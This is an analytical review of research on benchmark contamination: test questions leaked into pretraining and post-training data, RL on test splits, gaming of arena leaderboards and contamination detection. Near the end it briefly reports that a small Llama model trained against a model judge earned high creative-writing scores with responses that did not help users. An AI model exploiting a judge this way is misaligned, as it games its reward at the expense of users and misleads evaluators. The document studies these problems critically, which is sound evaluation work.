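In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Google's Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They trained the other on the same mixture, but with five copies each of two tests, GSM8K and MBPP (short Python tasks for beginners), scattered through the first 2 billion tokens. They then used either SFT or GRPO to tune both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which included no test questions.

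The contaminated models' scores jumped when they trained on the leaked data, then fell back as training continued on clean text. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. After tuning, the gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case, and to 4 points for the smallest Qwen model. The gap was usually wider after SFT than after GRPO.

A pretraining leak can therefore pass for a gain from reinforcement learning even when it barely shows in the base model's score.

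The gaps are small for tests of this size, however. If two models each answer about half of GSM8K's 1,319 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them, by the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use, is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,319) = 0.038

or 3.8 points. A 2-point gap in one model could therefore be chance. It is more convincing that the gap favoured the contaminated version in model after model. But the margin leaves out variation between training runs, which the experiment did not measure.

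Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on two benchmarks they had not leaked, HumanEval and GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions). After SFT, the contaminated versions had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also had a smaller advantage on the two unleaked ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skill.

That may be right, but GSM-Plus is a poor test of it. Its questions are edited from GSM8K's, so a model trained on the GSM8K test set has already been trained on close variants of them. HumanEval does not have this problem.

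The prompt wording could also explain part of the effect. The leaked questions used exactly the wording that Kocyigit and Yildirim used for testing. In mathematics, SFT used that wording too, so both the clean and contaminated models practised it. GRPO used a different layout, so with GRPO only the contaminated model had trained on the test's wording, which could help it on any test presented that way. The wording can't explain the whole effect, because the contaminated models had almost no advantage before GRPO. A fairer control would give the clean model the same number of fresh questions, equally well written and in the same wording.

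In larger models, the advantage after SFT was more confined to GSM8K, while the advantage after GRPO carried over better to GSM-Plus. This trend is tentative because it is based on only four models from two families.

### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of contamination levels on much smaller models. They pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-question MATH test and its solutions.

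Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all its training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally add.

These models had memorised the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero. Even a slight departure from the memorised text could ruin an answer. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly will reproduce a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the output more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

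The result doesn't show that larger models would also learn only the text. The uncontaminated models could solve almost no MATH problems, so they had little ability for the leaked solutions to improve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is at least 20 times larger, stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar questions.

Later training could strengthen or weaken the effect. Pretraining on fresh text weakened it, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. SFT on MATH's training questions made the test solutions more predictable to models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but less predictable to those that had seen more. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the heavily contaminated models were learning to generalise while forgetting the memorised solutions, and that the forgetting had the larger effect.

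### Close variants in a public training set

Exact copies of test questions are the easiest leaks to find. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for other leaks by searching Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", which they define as training items that teach a model enough to solve a test item, however different the wording.

The researchers first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They did this for all the data used to tune Olmo 3's Instruct version and for a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test question, they took 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger one checked the pairs the first had flagged. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to see how reliable the first judge was.

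Researchers found duplicates for every MBPP question and for 76% of 468 Codeforces problems. Standard filters caught few of them, and the best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, partly because the judge missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was a broader version of the test problem. But false alarms inflate the figures. With up to 500 candidates for each question, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce at least one false "duplicate" for 78% of questions. The second check should have removed some false alarms, but 190 labelled pairs are too few to rule out a 0.3% rate. A firmer minimum for Codeforces is 28%, the share of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. For MBPP that share was about 90%, so the finding there doesn't depend on rare false alarms.

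The definition of a duplicate matters even more. One MBPP task is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a function that does the same in another programming language. Any large collection of code will contain something like it. Another task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver must first notice that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1.

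Of the confirmed Codeforces pairs, 63% were different problems that used the same algorithm, and 15% were close to word for word. Most of the matches could therefore show a model the right method without showing it the test question. They still matter when a Codeforces score is used as evidence that a model can invent methods.

Olmo 3 also gives a rough idea of how much a leak in the reinforcement-learning data can raise a score. Its Instruct version scored 18% on ZebraLogic after SFT, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copied test puzzles only in the data for the last stage, and they think the leak probably caused the final rise of 4.5 points. But reinforcement learning might have raised the score without the leak, and training on preference pairs had already raised it by more than twice as much.

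### What training on close variants does

Finding duplicate questions doesn't show how much they raise a score. For each of three benchmarks, MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the questions and tested it on both halves. They also compared reworked questions with exact copies. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions. The related benchmarks were TrueDetective for MuSR's murder mysteries, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

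| Benchmark | Training | Half used in training (%) | Other half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Reworked stories | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
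| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The effect of training on leaked or closely similar questions varied widely. Training on half of MuSR raised the score on the other half by up to 22 points. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed the score, and training on more heavily reworked puzzles lowered it by more than 8 points. Exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly raised scores on those same tasks, while rewritten programs raised scores about equally on both halves of the benchmark.

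On MuSR, the model had evidently learned how to handle a type of story rather than particular questions. It may have learned much of that from Claude's reasoning, because worked solutions from a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, produced scores about 4 to 5 points lower. Training on the non-duplicate texts closest in meaning to MuSR raised the score by less than 3 points, which rules out general topic similarity as the cause. However, those texts also didn't offer practice at solving murder mysteries.

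The evidence that these gains are shallow is weaker than the table suggests. TrueDetective is a poor comparison, and so is ARC-Challenge, which tests science rather than logic puzzles. On HumanEval, the only well-matched comparison, training on rewritten MBPP programs raised the score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP itself. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both the weak comparisons and this exception.

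They also tested a duplication rate closer to the one they had found in real data, about four duplicates of a given MBPP question per 10,000 training examples. They trained each of three raw pretrained models on either 10,000 ordinary SFT examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. The table gives accuracy on the 125 questions left out, after ten passes through the data.

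| Model | No MuSR questions (%) | Reworked questions (%) | Exact copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The reworked questions raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models, which is good evidence that a small share of similar material can matter. However, part of Olmo's gain comes from a later drop in the comparison model's score, which was 57.4% after five passes. At that point, the reworked questions had not raised Olmo's accuracy at all.

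The proportion of these questions in the training data is realistic for simple programming tasks, but probably not for murder mysteries. One in 20 training examples was a MuSR question, whereas the search of Olmo 3's data had found none. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how the same questions would affect scores in reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on the test itself

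With reinforcement learning, a leaked question may affect the score much less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another directly on its test split, then gave both the test. They call the second copy the oracle and define an Oracle Performance Gap:

gap = (oracle's score − score after using the training split) ÷ oracle's score

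A large gap would mean that seeing the test questions gave the oracle an advantage. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO. DeepScaler here is a collection of about 40,000 contest problems, not the model DeepScaleR.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After 10% of the training split (%) | After the whole training split (%) | After the test split (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
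| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
| HEAD-QA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

Training on the test split instead of the training split raised scores by less than half a point on every benchmark. The gap was also small for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for Llama-3-8B, for a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and for other subjects. On the medical benchmark MedQA, for example, the Qwen model scored 78.6% after training on the training split and 79.0% after training on the test split.

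Chen and colleagues contrast this with SFT, which left a gap of 35% on MATH. That contrast is unreliable because their SFT runs damaged the model. The model scored 64.2% on MATH after SFT on the test split, below the 68.8% it scored with no training. On HEAD-QA, the paper reports identical scores for the untrained models and those given SFT on the test split, at both sizes, which looks like a mistake in the table.

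Despite its name, the oracle still got 26% of the MATH test questions wrong after five passes of training on them. By contrast, after ten passes of SFT on exact copies, Spiesberger and colleagues' Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on the MuSR questions it had trained on. GRPO can only reward correct answers that the model produces itself. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model had five attempts at each question per pass, or 25 in all. If it could solve a question 1% of the time, it had only a 22% chance of being rewarded at least once. Longer training with more attempts might leave a larger gap.

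Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *TTRL* that the answers add little. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions twice, once rewarding it for matching the correct answers and once for agreeing with its own most common answer. The two runs improved at almost the same pace.

Self-agreement works surprisingly well because a wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 24 and a model's eight attempts give 20, 20, 18, 15, 30, 9, 12 and 40. The majority answer is 20, so the two attempts that gave 20 are wrongly rewarded, and the other six correctly get nothing. On AIME 2024, the model's majority answer was initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given.

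Training on test questions without their answers raised this model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Most of that gain probably didn't depend on seeing those particular questions, because when Zuo and colleagues trained the model on one benchmark, it also improved on the others. Some of the gain came from writing shorter answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Wu and colleagues found that the model had memorised many MATH-500 questions before training began, so it may not have needed to be given the answers.

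### What does a gap near zero mean?

The gap could mean that reinforcement learning generalises fully within a benchmark, so that practising on the training questions helps as much as practising on the test questions. Chen and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the training and test splits are so alike that researchers can no longer use the test to distinguish real generalisation from fitting the benchmark.

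The two readings are compatible. The GRPO models did well on a held-out split, which rules out pure recall of the training questions but not habits specific to one benchmark. On HEAD-QA, a tenth of the training questions produced nearly 21 of the 23 points gained. That is probably too few questions to teach the model much medicine, but enough to teach it a habit as simple as answering in the expected form.

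Earlier leaks could also shrink the gap, because training on the test questions raises an oracle's score little if the base model has already memorised them. Chen and colleagues dismiss this because their trained models beat the untrained one. That result doesn't rule out earlier leaks, since training can also improve a model's recall of memorised material. The small gaps for Llama-3-8B are better evidence against a leak specific to Qwen.

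Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, lend some support to the second reading. Before comparing a base model with its tuned version, they gave both a short course of reinforcement learning, first on a single example and then on the benchmark's questions with majority-vote rewards. On reasoning tasks, most of the tuned model's lead disappeared. They conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. But the short course might also have improved the base model's reasoning, which would shrink the lead even if the tuned model's original gains were real.

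### Harder, more distant and altered questions

Chen and colleagues used three further tests to look for weaknesses that a held-out split would not reveal. In the first, they sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The 7-billion-parameter copies all averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest level, the copy trained on those problems scored 64%, while the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 52%, no better than the untrained model.

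The hardest-level specialist was answering its own training questions, so its 12-point advantage doesn't establish that easy training fails to carry over to hard problems. On a separate balanced test, it scored 52.5% on the hardest problems, against 50% for both the easiest-level copy and the untrained model. The advantage therefore looks mostly like memory of the training questions, which the Oracle Performance Gap had failed to detect. The smaller model's training did carry over to new problems. Its score on the hardest ones rose from 22.5% to 47.5% after the hardest training and to 32.5% after the easiest. These figures are rough because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, consistent with 40 problems per level, and because Chen and colleagues used the balanced test itself to choose which checkpoints to report.

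The distance test is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each set less similar in meaning to the training problems than the one before.

| Model | Closest (points) | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

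The gain shrinks at every step in both models, which is unlikely to be chance. The losses on the questions farthest from the training set are less certain, because 2.5 points is only two questions out of 80. Chen and colleagues overstate the larger model's result there when they describe its accuracy as collapsing below the untrained model's. Their training set was also deliberately narrow, so a model trained on a broad mixture might keep its gains on questions farther from its training data.

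The last test used problems that a language model had rewritten around false rules. One problem says to find how many divisors a number has by adding certain terms, when the real rule is to multiply them. Under the false rule 12 has five divisors, but the trained model answered six, the correct count under the real rule. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 5% unsolvable, too few to explain the drop.

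Chen and colleagues interpret the failures as recitation instead of reasoning. The models seem to fall back on familiar rules, but the comparison doesn't include the models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training strengthened or weakened the tendency. The right training can help with unfamiliar rules, as it did with the invented operations in *Mirage or Method?*. But those operations didn't contradict anything the model had learned, which probably made them easier to follow than a false rule about divisors.

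## Does training on arena data improve a model or only its arena score?

Training on arena data can greatly raise a model's score on arena-style tests. In the clearest experiment, it did not improve scores on a test of academic knowledge, but that experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Nvidia has since trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards based partly on arena votes, and their scores on arena-style tests rose too. An earlier Nvidia model also improved greatly on these tests without any arena data.

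### How votes become a score

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and since January 2026 has called itself simply Arena. Visitors can ask anything, don't know which two models are responding, and may declare a tie instead of voting for one. A plain win rate would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents, so the site estimates a strength π for each model such that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

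It then converts the strengths to a chess-style rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

Developers can train on the prompts that the site uses to test models. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated from records of 2 million votes that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

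Many prompts also recur. In a sample of about 197,000 prompts that Cohere received, removing duplicates cut the total by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts came from the same site, so a developer that trains a model on arena conversations is training it on requests similar to Arena-Hard's, and perhaps on some of the same ones.

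In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) distinguishes training on the test set from training on the test task. He considers the first clearly wrong but thinks the second may be legitimate, because a developer that wants to please people has good reason to train on as many of their preferences as possible. He thinks unequal access to the data is unfair, and that the site should release all of it.

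A model can please arena voters without pleasing users in general, though. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. Singh and colleagues also note that one sample of 33,000 arena conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

### A controlled experiment with SFT

Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model. They trained each copy on about 166,000 examples and varied only the share taken from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. They then used GPT-4o as a judge to compare each copy's responses to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

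| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, and the first 30% of arena data accounted for 19 of the 26 points gained. The MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the arena.

MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion because practice at conversation, from any source, would probably not help much with exam questions. Open-ended requests from people who don't use the arena would be a better test. The copies trained on more arena data also saw less of Cohere's other data, so their gains may have come from more practice at conversation of any kind. A fourth copy, trained on 70% ordinary user requests from another source, would have shown whether arena data in particular was responsible.

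LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment does not support any claim about the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a static set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues used Arena-Hard as a stand-in because its scores had closely tracked the live ranking, but that agreement was across very different models, not versions of the same model. The experiment therefore does not show how much the same training would raise a model's score on the live leaderboard.

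### Reinforcement learning with arena votes

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia used arena votes in reinforcement learning. Nvidia first trained a large Qwen3 model as a reward model, using human ratings from the HelpSteer3 dataset, some synthetic safety examples, and part of a public release of 140,000 arena votes. The reward model reads a conversation and two responses, reasons about them, then scores each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. During training, it was penalized more the further its scores were from the reference scores.

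Nvidia then trained the language model on the same prompts, with 16 responses to each. Nvidia arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt rather than the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, and its basic reward is the average of its two scores.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia's RLHF data to train another model built from the same pretrained model. Their paper, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, reports the model's Arena-Hard v2 scores before and after this training.

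| Training | Steps | Hard prompts (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation from three teachers | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

RLHF raised the creative-writing score by about 31 points and the hard-prompt score by 9. The last row shows a second way for the same preferences to reach a model. In this form of distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher model scores each token:

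advantage = log P(token, according to the teacher) − log P(token, according to the student)

The student therefore learns to favour tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. One of the three teachers was a version of the model trained with RLHF, so the student could learn to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly without receiving any reward from it. The student learned from this teacher in a third of the steps.

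The effect on other abilities is less clear. Yang and colleagues write that their RLHF stage did not harm performance in other domains, but they also say this kind of training can partly trade off against instruction-following.

These gains can't be credited to the arena votes alone, because the reward model also learned from HelpSteer3. An older Nvidia model made a large gain without arena votes. According to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), RLHF on prompts from HelpSteer2, a separate dataset, raised the 49-billion-parameter model's score on the first version of Arena-Hard from 69.1 to 88.1. The model also improved on every other benchmark Nvidia used except IFEval. Nvidia had not designed the prompts or the reward model for mathematics, code or science, and suggests that RLHF helped the model make better use of what it already knew. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained models also improved at mathematics,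 which fits that explanation.

HelpSteer2 was not wholly independent of Arena-Hard either, because its developers used the benchmark as one measure of helpfulness (*HelpSteer2*, 2024) and may have favoured data that did well on it. Still, the Llama-Nemotron result is good evidence that a higher Arena-Hard score can come with broader improvement. To isolate the effect of arena votes, a team would have to train one reward model on arena votes and another on the same number of votes from elsewhere, then use each in otherwise identical reinforcement learning.

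### Choosing the best of many private versions

A developer can also raise its arena score without training on arena data, by privately testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest.

Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and chance in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so chance alone will probably lift the top score to about 1,215. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. With 27 equally good versions, the expected excess is 2.0 standard deviations, or 20 points.

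In practice, versions also differ in quality. If their true scores vary by another 10 points, the apparent best of ten will score about 22 points above the average version, and about 11 of those points will be real. Those 11 points measure only how much more arena voters prefer that version, so selecting it fits the model to their tastes, much as training on their votes would.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer that picks the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

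The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation, with about 100 points for ten versions in a summary but about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates the benefit at about 11 points for 50 versions after 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, ignoring ties, the standard deviation of a score is about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points, or 2.25 standard deviations, above its true score. If the site then pools those votes with 3,000 new ones, the excess will fall by half. New votes do not remove an advantage that exists because voters actually prefer the chosen version.

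### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but Meta released a different one for download. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its responses in them were longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

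Formatting and length don't seem to explain the whole difference, because the experimental version fell only to fifth place with style control. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because picking the best of 27 equal versions would add about 20 points, and even a 38-point difference spanned only nine models in Singh and colleagues' test. The most plausible explanation is that Meta had successfully tuned the experimental version to give responses that arena voters like. The rankings don't show whether Meta used arena data for this, or whether that version was worse at anything else.

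Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets, and the rankings can be explained without it. Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

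### What LMArena defended and what it changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it also said it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people.

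LMArena and Singh and colleagues also disputed how much data open models receive, though their estimates nearly agree. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' estimates for all models with downloadable weights add up to 38.6%.

LMArena first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), any score that includes votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the developer tested. The site also keeps a public list of retired models.

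Another rule addresses what happened with Maverick. A developer can get a public score shortly before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has retested it.

Developers may still test several versions in private, withdraw them and receive the results confidentially. Arena also still gives them conversation data from those tests to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit, such as three, on how many versions each developer could test at once. The new rules reduce the benefit of luck, but developers can still fit their models to arena voters' preferences.

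### When the judge and the training data share a family

*HelpSteer2* describes an Arena-Hard set-up in which one OpenAI model compares the tested model's responses with those of another OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2 uses the same version of GPT-4 Turbo to write the baseline responses and to judge. If a judge favours writing like its own, it will favour that baseline, and perhaps also models that have learned to imitate its developer's other models.

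Nvidia's training and evaluation of Nemotron 3 Nano involved two such overlaps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models wrote responses for the chat part of its SFT data. Nvidia built the reward model from one of those Qwen3 models, so the language model learned to imitate Qwen's responses before it was trained on rewards from a Qwen-based judge. Nvidia then used GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to judge the Arena-Hard v2 responses.

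The effect of these overlaps on the score is unknown, but a model can score poorly even when its developer also made the judge. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 71.2% on hard prompts but only 25.9% on creative writing, where a Qwen3 model of similar size scored 66.0%. Yin and colleagues' models, which were built on Qwen, did much better with a Qwen judge than with Gemini. The Qwen judge may favour models from its own family, or Gemini may give every model lower scores.

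The small Llama model that scored 89.6% on creative writing after training against a judge is a stronger reason for concern. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that it earned high scores with responses that did not help the user. The training judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, and the benchmark judge was GPT-4.1, so a weakness common to OpenAI's models could explain why both scored these responses highly. The weakness could also be common to model judges in general. Scoring the same responses with a judge from an unrelated model family would help distinguish between these explanations.

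## How can one tell whether a model has seen a benchmark?

Anyone who has a model's training data can search it for the test questions. For most models only the developer has the data, so outsiders have to probe the finished model for signs that it was trained on the questions. A search gives much better evidence, but only about the data it covers.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for runs of words that the training data shares with the benchmark. These runs are called n-grams, where n is the length of the run. The MATH-500 question from earlier, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", has 14 words if symbols count as words, and therefore seven runs of eight. An exact copy contains all seven. Changing "integers" to "numbers" alters five of them, so the overlap falls from 100% to 29%. The paraphrase "How many exponents above 1 turn some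 whole number into 16,777,216?" shares no eight-word run with the original, although it has the same answer.

An embedding search, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo 3's data, is more likely to catch the paraphrase, but it also picks up harmless questions on the same topic or in the same style. A language model can then check each close pair, though here it would have to recognize that 16,777,216 is 2²⁴.

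NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the October report on two open models, describes a search that combines all three methods. NVIDIA compared the problem statement of each post-training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks, using shared runs of 8 and 13 words as well as embeddings. About 23 million samples and 30,000 questions made far too many pairs for a strong language model to read, so NVIDIA shortlisted the closest samples for each question and gave only those pairs to Claude Opus 4.6.

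The judge labelled each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer, a leak of the method or a harmless resemblance. It also rated how unfair an advantage the sample would give, from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removed samples rated 3 or 4 unless the judge had labelled the pair a harmless resemblance.

This removed 20,671 samples (14,793 for SFT and 5,878 for reinforcement learning), about 0.09% of the data. The removed samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. More than two thirds of those questions came from MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. MATH-500 had a larger share of its questions matched, at a quarter. The eight benchmarks without a match were mostly recent tests of agents or expert knowledge.

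Any filter based on shared words would have missed some of the leaks. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Other leaks were almost word for word, such as tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, that appeared in reinforcement-learning prompts with different file paths.

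NVIDIA tested what the search might miss by altering questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways and counting how many the search could still match to the originals.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1, matched (%) | GPQA-Diamond, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6 | 65.0 |
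| Some words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On Terminal-Bench, shared words alone identified 26% of the altered questions, embeddings 61% and the judge 87.5%. Across both benchmarks, the judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. It may make more mistakes in real use, where the shortlist contains the closest of 23 million samples. The real search can also miss more leaked samples, because any that don't reach the shortlist stay in the data.

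The search covered only the post-training data. NVIDIA built both models from earlier Nemotron models, whose pretraining data could already have included some of the same questions.

### Likelihood tests

The basic test is to feed a question to the model and average the log probabilities it assigns to the question's tokens. A high average, or equivalently a low perplexity, may indicate that the question was in the pretraining or SFT data.

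Low perplexity doesn't prove that a model has trained on a text, because simple or repetitive text has low perplexity anyway. Min-K%, a variant of the perplexity test, uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few surprising words. Another variant, the Zlib ratio, corrects for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The partial-question test that exposed Qwen2.5's memory of MATH-500 is stricter than any of these, because the model has to write the missing words itself.

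Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen seen item as more likely to have been seen than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called CoDeC, which checks whether showing a model one example from a dataset makes another easier for it to predict. If the dataset is new to the model, the example helps by showing its format and vocabulary. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt the model's recall of the exact wording.

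For each text x in a dataset of N texts, CoDeC calculates

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another example − average log-probability of x alone

The score is the share of texts that become less likely:

score = (number of texts with Δ(x) < 0) ÷ N

Suppose a dataset has four texts.

| Text | Alone | After another example | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.40 | −1.15 | +0.25 |
| B | −1.10 | −1.02 | +0.08 |
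| C | −0.62 | −0.70 | −0.08 |
| D | −1.25 | −1.05 | +0.20 |

Only text C became less likely, so the score is 25%. A real test needs about 100 texts for a stable score, so a single year's AIME is too small.

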